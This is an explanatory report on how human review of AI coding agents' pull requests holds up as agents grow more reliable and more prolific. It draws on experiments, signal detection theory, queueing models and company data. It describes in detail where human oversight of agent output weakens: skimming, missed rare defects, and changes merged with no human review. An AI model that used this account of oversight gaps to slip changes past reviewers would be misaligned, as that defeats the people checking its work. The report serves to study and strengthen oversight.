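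Khojah and colleagues checked whether participants in the experiment looked at code for less time in later files, or after they had already seen a labeled one, and found no clear effect of either. But this was a small test, with only four files in an hour. All four also contained faults, and habituation should set in when a reviewer repeatedly finds nothing wrong.

A label may change how long people look at code without changing what they decide. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions directly, in the experiment with 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues summarize. Participants reviewed a code change that already had a comment and a revision proposed in response. On GitHub, a reviewer can accept such a revision with a single click.

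Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code and whether they labeled the revision as written by a person or an AI. Reviewers could make a mistake by accepting an incorrect revision or rejecting a correct one. Unlike complexity, the label had no statistically supported effect on either kind of mistake, and there was no clear sign that it mattered more when the code was complex.

This can be reconciled with the eye-tracking results. Participants in one experiment looked longer at code with an AI label, and participants in the other made about the same decisions with and without one, so the extra time may not have been enough to change decisions. A statistically non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small effect. Rahman and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they believed a machine had written them,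 but the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before language models.

Neither of the two recent experiments found that people are more careless with code when it is labeled as AI-written. But participants were looking at strangers' code in a study, and each saw the label a few times at most. The results may not apply to someone who has approved 200 changes from the same agent on their own project.

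### What each design can show about change over time

| Evidence | Follows the same people | Measures how closely they looked | Uses known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in AIDev (Yu and colleagues) | Yes, for up to 178 days | No, only decisions, comments and waiting time | No |
| Testers' permission prompts (Anthropic) | No, one dangerous command per person | Only whether they refused it | Yes |
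| Eye tracking (Khojah and colleagues) | For about an hour | Yes | Yes, but did not score who found them |
| Accepting revisions (Singh and colleagues) | No | No, only decisions | Yes |

In the AIDev data, people's behavior toward agents' pull requests changed modestly over several months, but the data can't show whether people became careless. The tester experiment comes closest to showing a loss of vigilance, but it looked only at single commands within one session. The label experiments measured how people treat AI-written code at one moment. They rule out an immediate drop in care among the participants tested, but provide little evidence about a gradual one.

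A company could run the missing study on its own teams. It would occasionally add a known fault to an agent's pull request, record whether the reviewer caught it, and stop the change before it reached customers. After several months, it could compare the share of planted faults each reviewer missed with the share that person missed at the start. The reviewers would have to agree to this beforehand, and knowing about the planted faults might make them read more carefully. The faults would also have to be rare, because finding them often would give reviewers a reason to keep looking closely.

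## Why would a high approval rate make people skim?

Planting faults in code can reveal whether reviewers miss more as the months go by, but not why. Some may skim because careful reading no longer seems worth the effort, which may be a sensible choice. Others may lose focus after an hour of correct code, and they can't fix that by deciding to be careful. Psychologists have studied several mechanisms that could link frequent approval to shallow reading, mostly using X-ray images, laboratory displays and flight simulators. Whether their results apply to code is largely untested.

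### When reading stops paying for itself

Reading a change takes time, and as agents improve, it turns up fewer defects. On average, reading pays when

```
q × d × L > c
```

Here *q* is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, *d* is the chance that a reviewer who reads the change finds the defect, *L* is the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* is the cost of reading.

Suppose careful reading costs $60 of a reviewer's time and finds half of all serious defects, and a missed defect costs $10,000. If 5% of changes have a serious defect, carefully reading a change saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $250, well above the $60 cost. If only 1% do, it saves $50, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is 1.2%.

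The same calculation can explain why people skim rather than stop reading. If a skim costs 10 dollars and finds a fifth of the defects, then at a defect rate of 5%, careful reading gains 190 dollars per change and skimming gains 90. At 1%, careful reading loses 10 dollars per change and skimming still gains 10. A reviewer who does this calculation will switch from careful reading to skimming as the agent improves, even if they are no lazier or more tired than before.

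But the result depends heavily on *L*, the cost of a defect. If a defect in payment code costs 100,000 dollars, careful reading saves 500 dollars per change even at a defect rate of 1%.

The formula also leaves out what reviewers learn about the program by reading, which Naur would have considered a large part of the benefit. Reviewers also seldom bear the whole loss from a defect they miss. If their share is a loss equivalent to 1,000 dollars, perhaps from embarrassment and a lost weekend, careful reading is worth only 25 dollars to them at a defect rate of 5%, so they would skim when the company would want them to read.

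### Rare defects and the threshold for objecting

Reviewers could also miss a larger share of defects even if they read just as carefully. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains how this could happen.

In this theory, each change looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Defective changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound changes look worse than some defective ones. The reviewer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and objects to anything above it. Approving a defective change is a miss, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The reviewer's ability, called sensitivity and written *d′* (unrelated to the *d* above), is the distance between the average suspiciousness of defective and sound changes, in standard deviations.

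If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer sets the threshold at

```
x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d′
```

where *x* is the distance from the average sound change and *p* is the prevalence, the share of changes that are defective. The rarer defects are, the more likely it is that an odd-looking change is sound after all, so the threshold rises. The table shows the results for a sensitivity of 2.

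| Prevalence of defects | Threshold | Defects caught | Sound changes questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in all three rows. Out of 1,000 changes at 20% prevalence, they miss 76 of the 200 defects and question 36 sound changes. At 2% prevalence, they miss about 17 of the 20 defects and question about two sound changes. The miss rate more than doubles, but total errors fall from 112 to about 18.

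The assumption of equal payoffs matters a great deal because a missed defect usually does far more harm than an unnecessary question. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the ideal observer at 2% prevalence catches 58% of defects and questions 3.6% of sound changes. So a reviewer who catches only 17% is just as able to detect defects, but may be using a threshold suited to much lower stakes.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites studies in which *d′* was less valid than another measure when experimenters varied how often targets appeared. The other measure allows evidence from targets to vary more than evidence from everything else.

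### The prevalence effect in X-rays and mammograms

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

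*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports a similar result with 20 young adults, who could look at each picture for as long as they wanted. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and after these corrections the increase in misses was small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. But in later experiments with realistic luggage images, the prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers.

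Radiologists show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, with the consent of its 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

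| Search | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% | 30% (at 1% prevalence) |
| Tools among other objects (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31% (at 2%) |
| The same, with corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (at 2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30% (at about 1%) |

The mammogram study is the most relevant to code review because it tested experts doing their own jobs. Its weakness is that the radiologists saw cancer rarely in the clinic and often in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when the patients seem real, so lower motivation probably doesn't explain the extra misses in the clinic.

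Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. An earlier radiology experiment found that prevalence did not significantly affect accuracy. A reanalysis by the same researchers found that readers' confidence had shifted with prevalence, which fits a higher threshold for reporting an abnormality with no change in the ability to detect one.

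Haste could also produce misses, but it doesn't explain everything. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of a baggage experiment in which 98% of bags contained a target. Participants raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold for answering "present" would predict, but their "present" answers did not get faster. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

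A steady supply of minor problems may not keep reviewers alert to serious ones. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two targets at once and missed more of the rarer one. General tiredness should have affected both, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. A more extreme example comes from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players check luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize, or new to many players.

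This matters for pull requests because reviewers in AIDev approved in fewer than half of their reviews. They regularly found something to discuss, but a defect like the double charge in the retry change could still be extremely rare. If the results carry over to code, a reviewer could write ten useful comments a day about names and duplicated functions and still be badly prepared to spot that defect.

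No one seems to have tested this with code, and there are reasons to expect different results. A tool or a tumor is visible in the image, but a reviewer has to infer from how the code behaves that it would charge a customer twice. A reviewer can also ask a question before deciding, while the volunteers had to answer "present" or "absent". Permission prompts are closer to the laboratory task, because people answer them in seconds and nearly always the same way.

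### Wandering minds

People get worse at spotting occasional signals the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the air force, whose radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

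Signals in such experiments disappear if nobody notices them in time, but a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A diff stays in view too. A vigilance decrement would produce more misses late in a session and fewer after a break. It could contribute to the drop in refusals that Anthropic found among testers who had answered many permission prompts. It doesn't explain a change over several months, such as the one Yu and colleagues measured, unless people's review sessions also got longer.

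People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched for a T among L shapes 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, knowing the prevalence helped little in predicting misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

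Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much but not all of the prevalence effect, but one of their results makes this less convincing. The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering than the other group after displays with a T, but not clearly more after displays without one. Participants couldn't know beforehand which displays would contain a T, so their minds should have wandered about equally before both. Perhaps finding the T made people more likely to say they had been paying attention. In that case, part of the link between mind wandering and missing the T would come from how people answered the question.

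If they are right, though, this matters for review in practice, because a reviewer who has set a high threshold for flagging problems can lower it when told that a change is risky, but one whose mind is wandering won't notice the suspicious line in the first place.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency is when people monitor an automated system too little because they expect it to work, and so miss failures they would have noticed doing the task by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Much of that research comes from flight simulations in which people steer or manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges and occasionally fails.

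Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. People who only monitor the automation tend to catch its failures. Complacency is also worse when the automation has been consistently reliable, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat it as a problem of where people direct their attention, not as fatigue.

This resembles a developer reviewing an agent's pull requests between meetings and their own work. The reviewer may also rely on automated checks and pay less attention to the code because the tests have passed. But the simulator studies measured whether people glanced at a gauge often enough, while a reviewer could look at every line of a diff and still not do the reasoning needed to find a defect.

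Complacency should depend on who or what wrote the change, unlike an effect of the rarity of mistakes alone. If a colleague and an agent make equally few mistakes, a complacent reviewer will read the agent's code less closely, while a reviewer affected only by rarity will read both equally closely. The experiments with AI labels couldn't test this because the participants had no history with the supposed AI tool.

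### A missed defect looks like a correct approval

A reviewer who questions a sound change usually learns of the mistake quickly, because whoever wants it merged will explain why the code is fine. But if they approve a defective change, they may never hear about it. The retry change would merge like any other, and the complaint about a double charge might reach somebody in finance three weeks later. This feedback corrects reviewers for being too strict far more often than for being too lenient, so it could by itself raise their threshold for questioning a change. Wolfe notes that airport screeners and radiologists also get partial feedback at best.

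A long run of approvals is therefore weaker evidence of good code than it feels. Suppose a reviewer has approved *n* changes in a row without finding a defect. If a share *q* of changes is defective and the reviewer notices each defect with probability *d*, the chance of such a clean record is

```
(1 − q × d)^n
```

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, the 95% upper bound:

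```
q ≈ 3 / (n × d)
```

With 100 approvals and a reviewer who notices a fifth of defects, the bound is 3 / (100 × 0.2) = 15%, so the agent could have put serious defects into up to about 15 of those changes. The calculation assumes that the defect rate stays the same and that nobody learns of a defect in any other way. If the team reliably traces failures back to the changes that caused them, the approval record is better evidence of the agent's reliability.

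Combining this bound with the formula for when reading pays shows how much experience would justify skimming. Careful reading stops paying when *q* falls below *c* / (*d* × *L*). To be 95% sure that it has, the reviewer needs

```
n > 3 × L / c
```

The probability *d* cancels out, as long as the reviewer read the earlier changes with the same care. If a defect costs 10,000 dollars and reading costs 60, the reviewer needs 500 approvals without finding a defect. For the payment code, where a defect costs 100,000 dollars, they need 5,000. For documentation, where a mistake might cost 1,000 dollars, they need 50.

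A standard of 95% certainty is arguably too strict for an everyday decision about time. A reviewer who starts with no idea how often reading will turn up a defect, and who goes by the average estimate, could stop reading the 10,000-dollar changes carefully after about 165 clean ones. That is still far more than the 17 reviews of agents' changes that the median reviewer submitted in the study by Yu and colleagues. Most reviewers in the study could not have justified skimming such changes from their own record alone, though they might also have known about their colleagues' experience.

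A clean record is also weaker evidence that skimming is safe if the reviewer was already skimming. If those skims caught a fifth of defects, and careful reading would have caught half, the reviewer needs 1,250 clean approvals instead of 500 for the same evidence. They will probably feel more confident anyway, because noticing fewer defects makes their record look cleaner. A new version of the agent also makes the old record less useful, whether the new version is better or worse.

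### What practitioners blame

Professional code reviewers mostly give other reasons for skimming. Agarwal and colleagues built a causal theory from what practitioners write about review in blog posts and Reddit discussions. Language models filtered a large collection of documents and labelled the claims in a sample of 3,100. The researchers then decided by hand which factors to include and how they influence one another. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships, with 17 propositions for other researchers to test.

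In this theory, people read less closely mainly because they have too much to review (the subject of the next section), have lost the motivation to do it well, or are reading code that looks polished. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Skepticism about AI-written code leads people to read more slowly and find more problems. None of the theory's 17 propositions mentions approval rates or rare defects.

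That omission is only weak evidence against the prevalence effect. People can easily notice a long queue, but not the defects they missed or a gradual change in their own threshold, so they would be unlikely to write about either. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers become more skeptical when they see an AI tool's output vary from run to run. A high approval rate would fit easily into this theory, since a long series of good changes might make reviewers less skeptical, although the theory doesn't include this.

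Unlike rare defects, polished code could lower reviewers' sensitivity, in signal detection terms, by making defective changes look more like sound ones. If the ideal observer's sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 while prevalence stays at 20%, they catch only 19% of defects, almost as few as when prevalence fell to 2%. But they still question 3% of sound changes, compared with 0.2% when defects were rare. A team might therefore be able to tell the two causes apart, but only if it counts needless objections as well as missed defects.

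Under this theory, skimming would also make careful reading less worthwhile over time. Reviewers who skim get less practice and learn less about the program, so they find fewer defects when they do read carefully. At a defect rate of 2%, careful reading that finds half of the defects saves 100 dollars per change, which is more than its cost of 60 dollars. If earlier skimming has reduced the reviewer's skill so much that careful reading finds only a quarter of the defects, it saves 50 dollars, and skimming becomes the correct choice.

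Agarwal and colleagues say they have proposed their theory but not validated it. Their sources overrepresent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with products to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. The theory is a good record of what practitioners believe, and the relationships it proposes are specific enough to test.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and a rising approval rate is consistent with nearly all of them. A team can help tell them apart by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, because the mechanisms should then produce different results.

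| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Economy of effort | Reviewers keep reading closely where a defect would be expensive |
| Higher threshold for rare defects | More frequent defects lead reviewers to catch a larger share and to question more sound changes |
| Vigilance decrement | Misses rise during a session and fall after a break |
| Automation complacency | Busy reviewers read an agent's changes less closely than equally reliable changes by a colleague |
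| Missing feedback | Reviewers become more careful when they learn which defects they missed |
| Polished code | Reviewers miss more when the same defect sits in tidier code |

Visual search experiments give a hint about the first two. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. If reviewers behave the same way, telling them that a payment defect is expensive will help, but won't fully make up for how rarely they see one.

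An experiment on code would have to vary how often defects occur while keeping the workload, the type of change and the style of the code the same. The main obstacle is the amount of reading. At 2% prevalence, a reviewer would have to review 1,000 changes to encounter 20 defects, which would take about 500 hours at half an hour each. Evans and colleagues had the same problem with mammograms, and solved it by spreading the planted cases across a whole practice and treating its 14 radiologists as a single observer. A large software team could do the same with planted defects. This would show how the team's miss rate depends on prevalence, but very little about any one reviewer.

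## What happens to review when the volume of code rises?

When agents produce more changes than a team's reviewers have time for, the team can ask more people to review, let changes wait longer, spend less time on each one, or merge some without human review. The most detailed record of how a company made these choices comes from one that set out to produce more code.

### One company's plan to double its output

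In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month and put no limit on what engineers could spend on commercial AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

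The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started at different times. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early users already submitted far more pull requests before they had the tools.

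The design assumes that, without AI, the developers who adopted it would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their flat output in the months before adoption supports this assumption. But if some of them also decided to work harder in the month they started using AI, the estimated effect of the tools would include the results of that extra effort.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI tools and kept growing as they used them more. It is less certain that AI caused the later growth, because productive developers also use AI more. Developers don't seem to have raised their counts by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed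 lines to 61.

Reviewers had to deal with the total volume, which grew faster than output per developer:

| | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
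| Pull requests with only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |

These figures cover the whole company and have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about AI's effect than the estimates for individual developers. Automated review partly replaced human review, and late in the period the company began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some pull requests from start to finish.

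The amount of human reviewing increased even though the percentages fell. If the shares and the volume refer to about the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a substantive review rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.67). There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the increase per person would be slight. Consistent with this, the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Over the same period, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

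A reviewer who became habituated would probably write fewer substantive reviews over time. Here the number per reviewer stayed about the same, so it seems more likely that reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reviewing and approved the rest quickly. The data can't confirm this because they don't measure how carefully anyone read before approving.

### Less time for each line

The pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored were also larger than the others, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41. Suppose a reviewer with one hour a day for review used to receive four changes of 41 lines, or 164 lines, and now receives eight changes of 66 lines, or 528 lines. The time per change has halved, from 15 minutes to seven and a half, but the time per line has fallen by 69%, from 22 seconds to just under 7. Reading at the old pace would take about three and a quarter hours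 a day.

Researchers studied how review speed affects defect detection long before coding agents existed. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk analyzed programs from a training course in which programmers recorded the time they spent and the defects they found. Those who reviewed more slowly removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in their code. SmartBear published a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at the network equipment company Cisco and, based on the results, recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour.

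The reviewer in the example used to read 164 lines an hour, which was within both limits, and now exceeds both. But the limits are rough. The programmers in the training course were reviewing their own small exercises. SmartBear sold code review software, and its study counted the defects that reviewers reported, with no independent list of those they missed. People also slow down when they find a problem, so slow reading can be a result of finding defects as well as a cause.

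The 31% is also an average, and a good reviewer would spend more of the time on the riskiest lines. But they first have to find those lines, which takes longer in a larger change.

### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

Reviewers who refuse to read faster will build up a queue. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who handles changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, and the time each review takes also varies at random around an average. The average time from submission to the end of the review is then

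```
T = S / (1 − ρ)
```

where *S* is the average time a review takes and *ρ* is the load, the share of the available review time that incoming changes use up. If a review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer has an hour a day, they can handle at most four changes a day.

| Changes per day | Load | Average time to finish, in review times | In working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3.2 | 80% | 5 | 1.25 |
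| 3.6 | 90% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 20 | 5 |

Going from 3.2 changes a day to 3.8 adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work, but the average change takes four times as long to get through review. This is because changes sometimes arrive in bunches, and the reviewer needs spare time to work off the backlog. At 3.2 changes a day (80% load), a fifth of the reviewer's time is spare, but at 3.8 (95% load) only a twentieth is. If changes arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue grows without limit.

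Waits on real teams can be shorter or longer than this model predicts. Teams share work between reviewers and move urgent changes to the front of the queue, which shortens the waits that matter most. But a developer who starts several agents at the same time may submit all their changes at once, and large batches make waits longer. People also review differently when the queue is long.

At He and colleagues' company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for merged pull requests rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours. It then fell in early 2026, although developers were submitting more than ever. The time fell because a smaller share of pull requests received a substantive review, not because reviewing got faster. For pull requests that did receive one, the 90th-percentile time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

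The company had shortened the average wait by sending fewer changes to the people who read them closely. A manager who looked only at that average would have wrongly concluded that the company had solved its review problem.

### Why reviews of AI-authored changes took longer

After the company announced its goal, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. Both figures compare pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size. They are compatible with the decline in substantive review, which is a change over time across all pull requests. Within a month, AI-authored and other pull requests were about equally likely to receive a human review.

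The extra time doesn't seem to come from more rounds of correction, because both kinds of changes went through about the same number. He and colleagues interpret the comments as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-authored changes. They see the delay as what one would expect when code is written faster but review capacity doesn't increase.

The second part of this explanation is incomplete. A shortage of reviewers explains why everything takes longer, but an AI-authored pull request and a human-authored one submitted in the same month face the same shortage. A queue would delay the AI-authored one more only if reviewers put it off or interrupted their work on it more often, which they may do. Reviewers may also need longer to work out the intent of code that nobody thought through, or the developer may be slower to answer questions about code they didn't write.

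The labeling could also explain part of the difference. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and developers may have given AI harder tasks, whose pull requests take longer to review regardless of size. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests had the label, and the rest may have been unusual, such as small manual corrections that were quick to approve.

Like the waiting times in AIDev, the 20% doesn't measure reading time. AI-authored changes also waited about 15% longer for their first review. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports a much larger gap, citing LinearB, a company that sells tools for measuring and managing software development. By LinearB's figure, agents' changes wait more than five times as long for review as others.

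LinearB's data cover a much broader sample, with 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organizations. But its comparison may reflect who submitted the changes and how urgent they were. He and colleagues largely removed those differences by comparing each developer's own pull requests. ETN mentions that a change an agent makes independently may have no clear owner to push it through review. Every pull request He and colleagues compared had a developer's name on it, which may be a large part of why the delay at their company was so much shorter.

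### A flat revert rate

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly while human review decreased. If quicker approvals had let many more serious defects through, the company should have had to revert more changes. The decline is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is also how He and colleagues interpret it.

The revert rate can't show that the code stayed as good as before. Developers revert a change when it causes an obvious problem soon after the merge and nothing else depends on it yet. If the team found the double charge in the retry example three weeks later, they would probably add the missing key in a new pull request and keep the rest of the change. That fix wouldn't affect the revert rate, and neither would code that works but is needlessly hard to maintain.

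A flat rate can also hide a growing number of failures. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, its revert rate is 2%. If it merges 3,000 and reverts 60, the rate is still 2%, but its customers have encountered three times as many problems. Reverts per developer also grew at the company He and colleagues studied, though more slowly than pull requests (an estimated 1.4 times against 1.8).

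AI-authored pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests. This means that developers rarely used AI to write reverts. It doesn't show how often they reverted AI-written code.

He and colleagues therefore also looked at bug fixes. Fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects that nobody had found time for or new ones that AI had introduced. After an AI-authored pull request, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix in the same repository within a week. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they mostly seem to have been busier in general. The check doesn't show whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and it misses defects that a colleague repaired or that took longer than two weeks to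 appear.

Averages over all agents may also hide differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents in public projects and found that the odds of a revert were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. A company that switched agents while cutting back on review could see a steady revert rate because the two effects cancelled out.

### Longer waits at 700 companies

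He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, used records from more than 700 companies, with over 700,000 employees, between 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing engineering work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton combined direct measures of AI use with activity on GitHub to determine when each company adopted AI tools. They compared companies before and after adoption, again with a difference-in-differences design.

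After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* also reports that the share of pull requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled and that comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of employees who took part in review rose by 14%.

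Press accounts have mixed up some of these numbers. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) gives average times of 7.03 and 10.48 days, which fits a 49% longer wait, but one of its summary points applies the 49% to comments. Accounts also differ on a figure of 10.8%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) describes it as the share of pull requests in which AI took part in review, whereas UA.News describes it as the share for which agents were responsible. Infobae's version fits better with the surrounding figures, which all concern AI's part in reviewing.

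As the volume of code rose in these companies, changes typically waited longer and reviewers asked for more corrections, which suggests that reviewers have not started approving changes with little scrutiny everywhere. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, reviewers left a growing share of pull requests without comment. One possible reason is that this company had a public target for merged pull requests, which rewarded everyone for getting changes merged.

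The simple queue model can account for a wait of this size. If the number of pull requests rises by 23% and the number of reviewers by 14%, the load on each reviewer rises by about 8%. An increase in load from 81% to 87% would then make the average wait 49% longer. This assumes that each review takes as long as before, which is unlikely when reviewers ask for changes more often. Part of the added time is probably spent by the author or the agent revising the code.

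AI may account for some of the increase in comments. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, and AI wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI had written almost none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). Reviewers who also have to read the AI comments still have more to read than before.

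Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how quickly companies completed the tasks and larger features in their planning software. The size and complexity of these tasks didn't change either. Review is a plausible reason, but not the only one. If a product manager plans ten features a quarter, the team may finish ten however fast it writes code. Jellyfish lists gathering requirements, making design decisions, testing and deployment as other possible limits, and suggests that engineers may have used the time they saved to test more thoroughly or fix old problems in the code.

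Jellyfish made those suggestions in a post about a preliminary version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. At the time, it reported from its own data and its customers that pull requests were moving through the process faster. The preliminary version also found no significant increase in features shipped. Pull requests probably slowed later because AI assistants, which complete code a person is writing, were more common in the earlier data, and the long waits came with agents. If so, the number of features shipped did not rise either when review was getting faster or when it was getting slower, which suggests that review was not the only limit.

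Chen and Stratton expect the review bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking, according to Infobae, but their data did not yet show this. Most companies had adopted agents only recently and were still working out how to use them.

Many practitioners agree that review has become the bottleneck. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a survey of 1,528 people in software development, security and operations, in which 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab, which ran the survey, sells a platform for those later steps. The survey also gave respondents a statement to agree with, which tends to produce higher numbers than an open question.

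When nobody organizes the extra reviewing, one developer often does it alone, as public projects show. Raida and Hou at the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer both reviewed and revised the agent's work in 78.9% of them. Even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests over the three months, most had just one reviewer. But the typical project received only one or two agent pull requests in that time, so few had a volume problem yet.

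### From lines of code to releases

Review is one of the stages between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how the gains from AI shrink across these stages. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on which AI tools each one used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' activity changed.

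Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own until a task is finished. With all three in use, the estimated increases were:

| What they counted | Multiple of activity without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
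| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. How much the final output can grow depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is close to that. For a single stage in which code and human effort have equal weight, the model gives

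```
Y = (½ · X^−3 + ½ · H^−3)^(−1/3)
```

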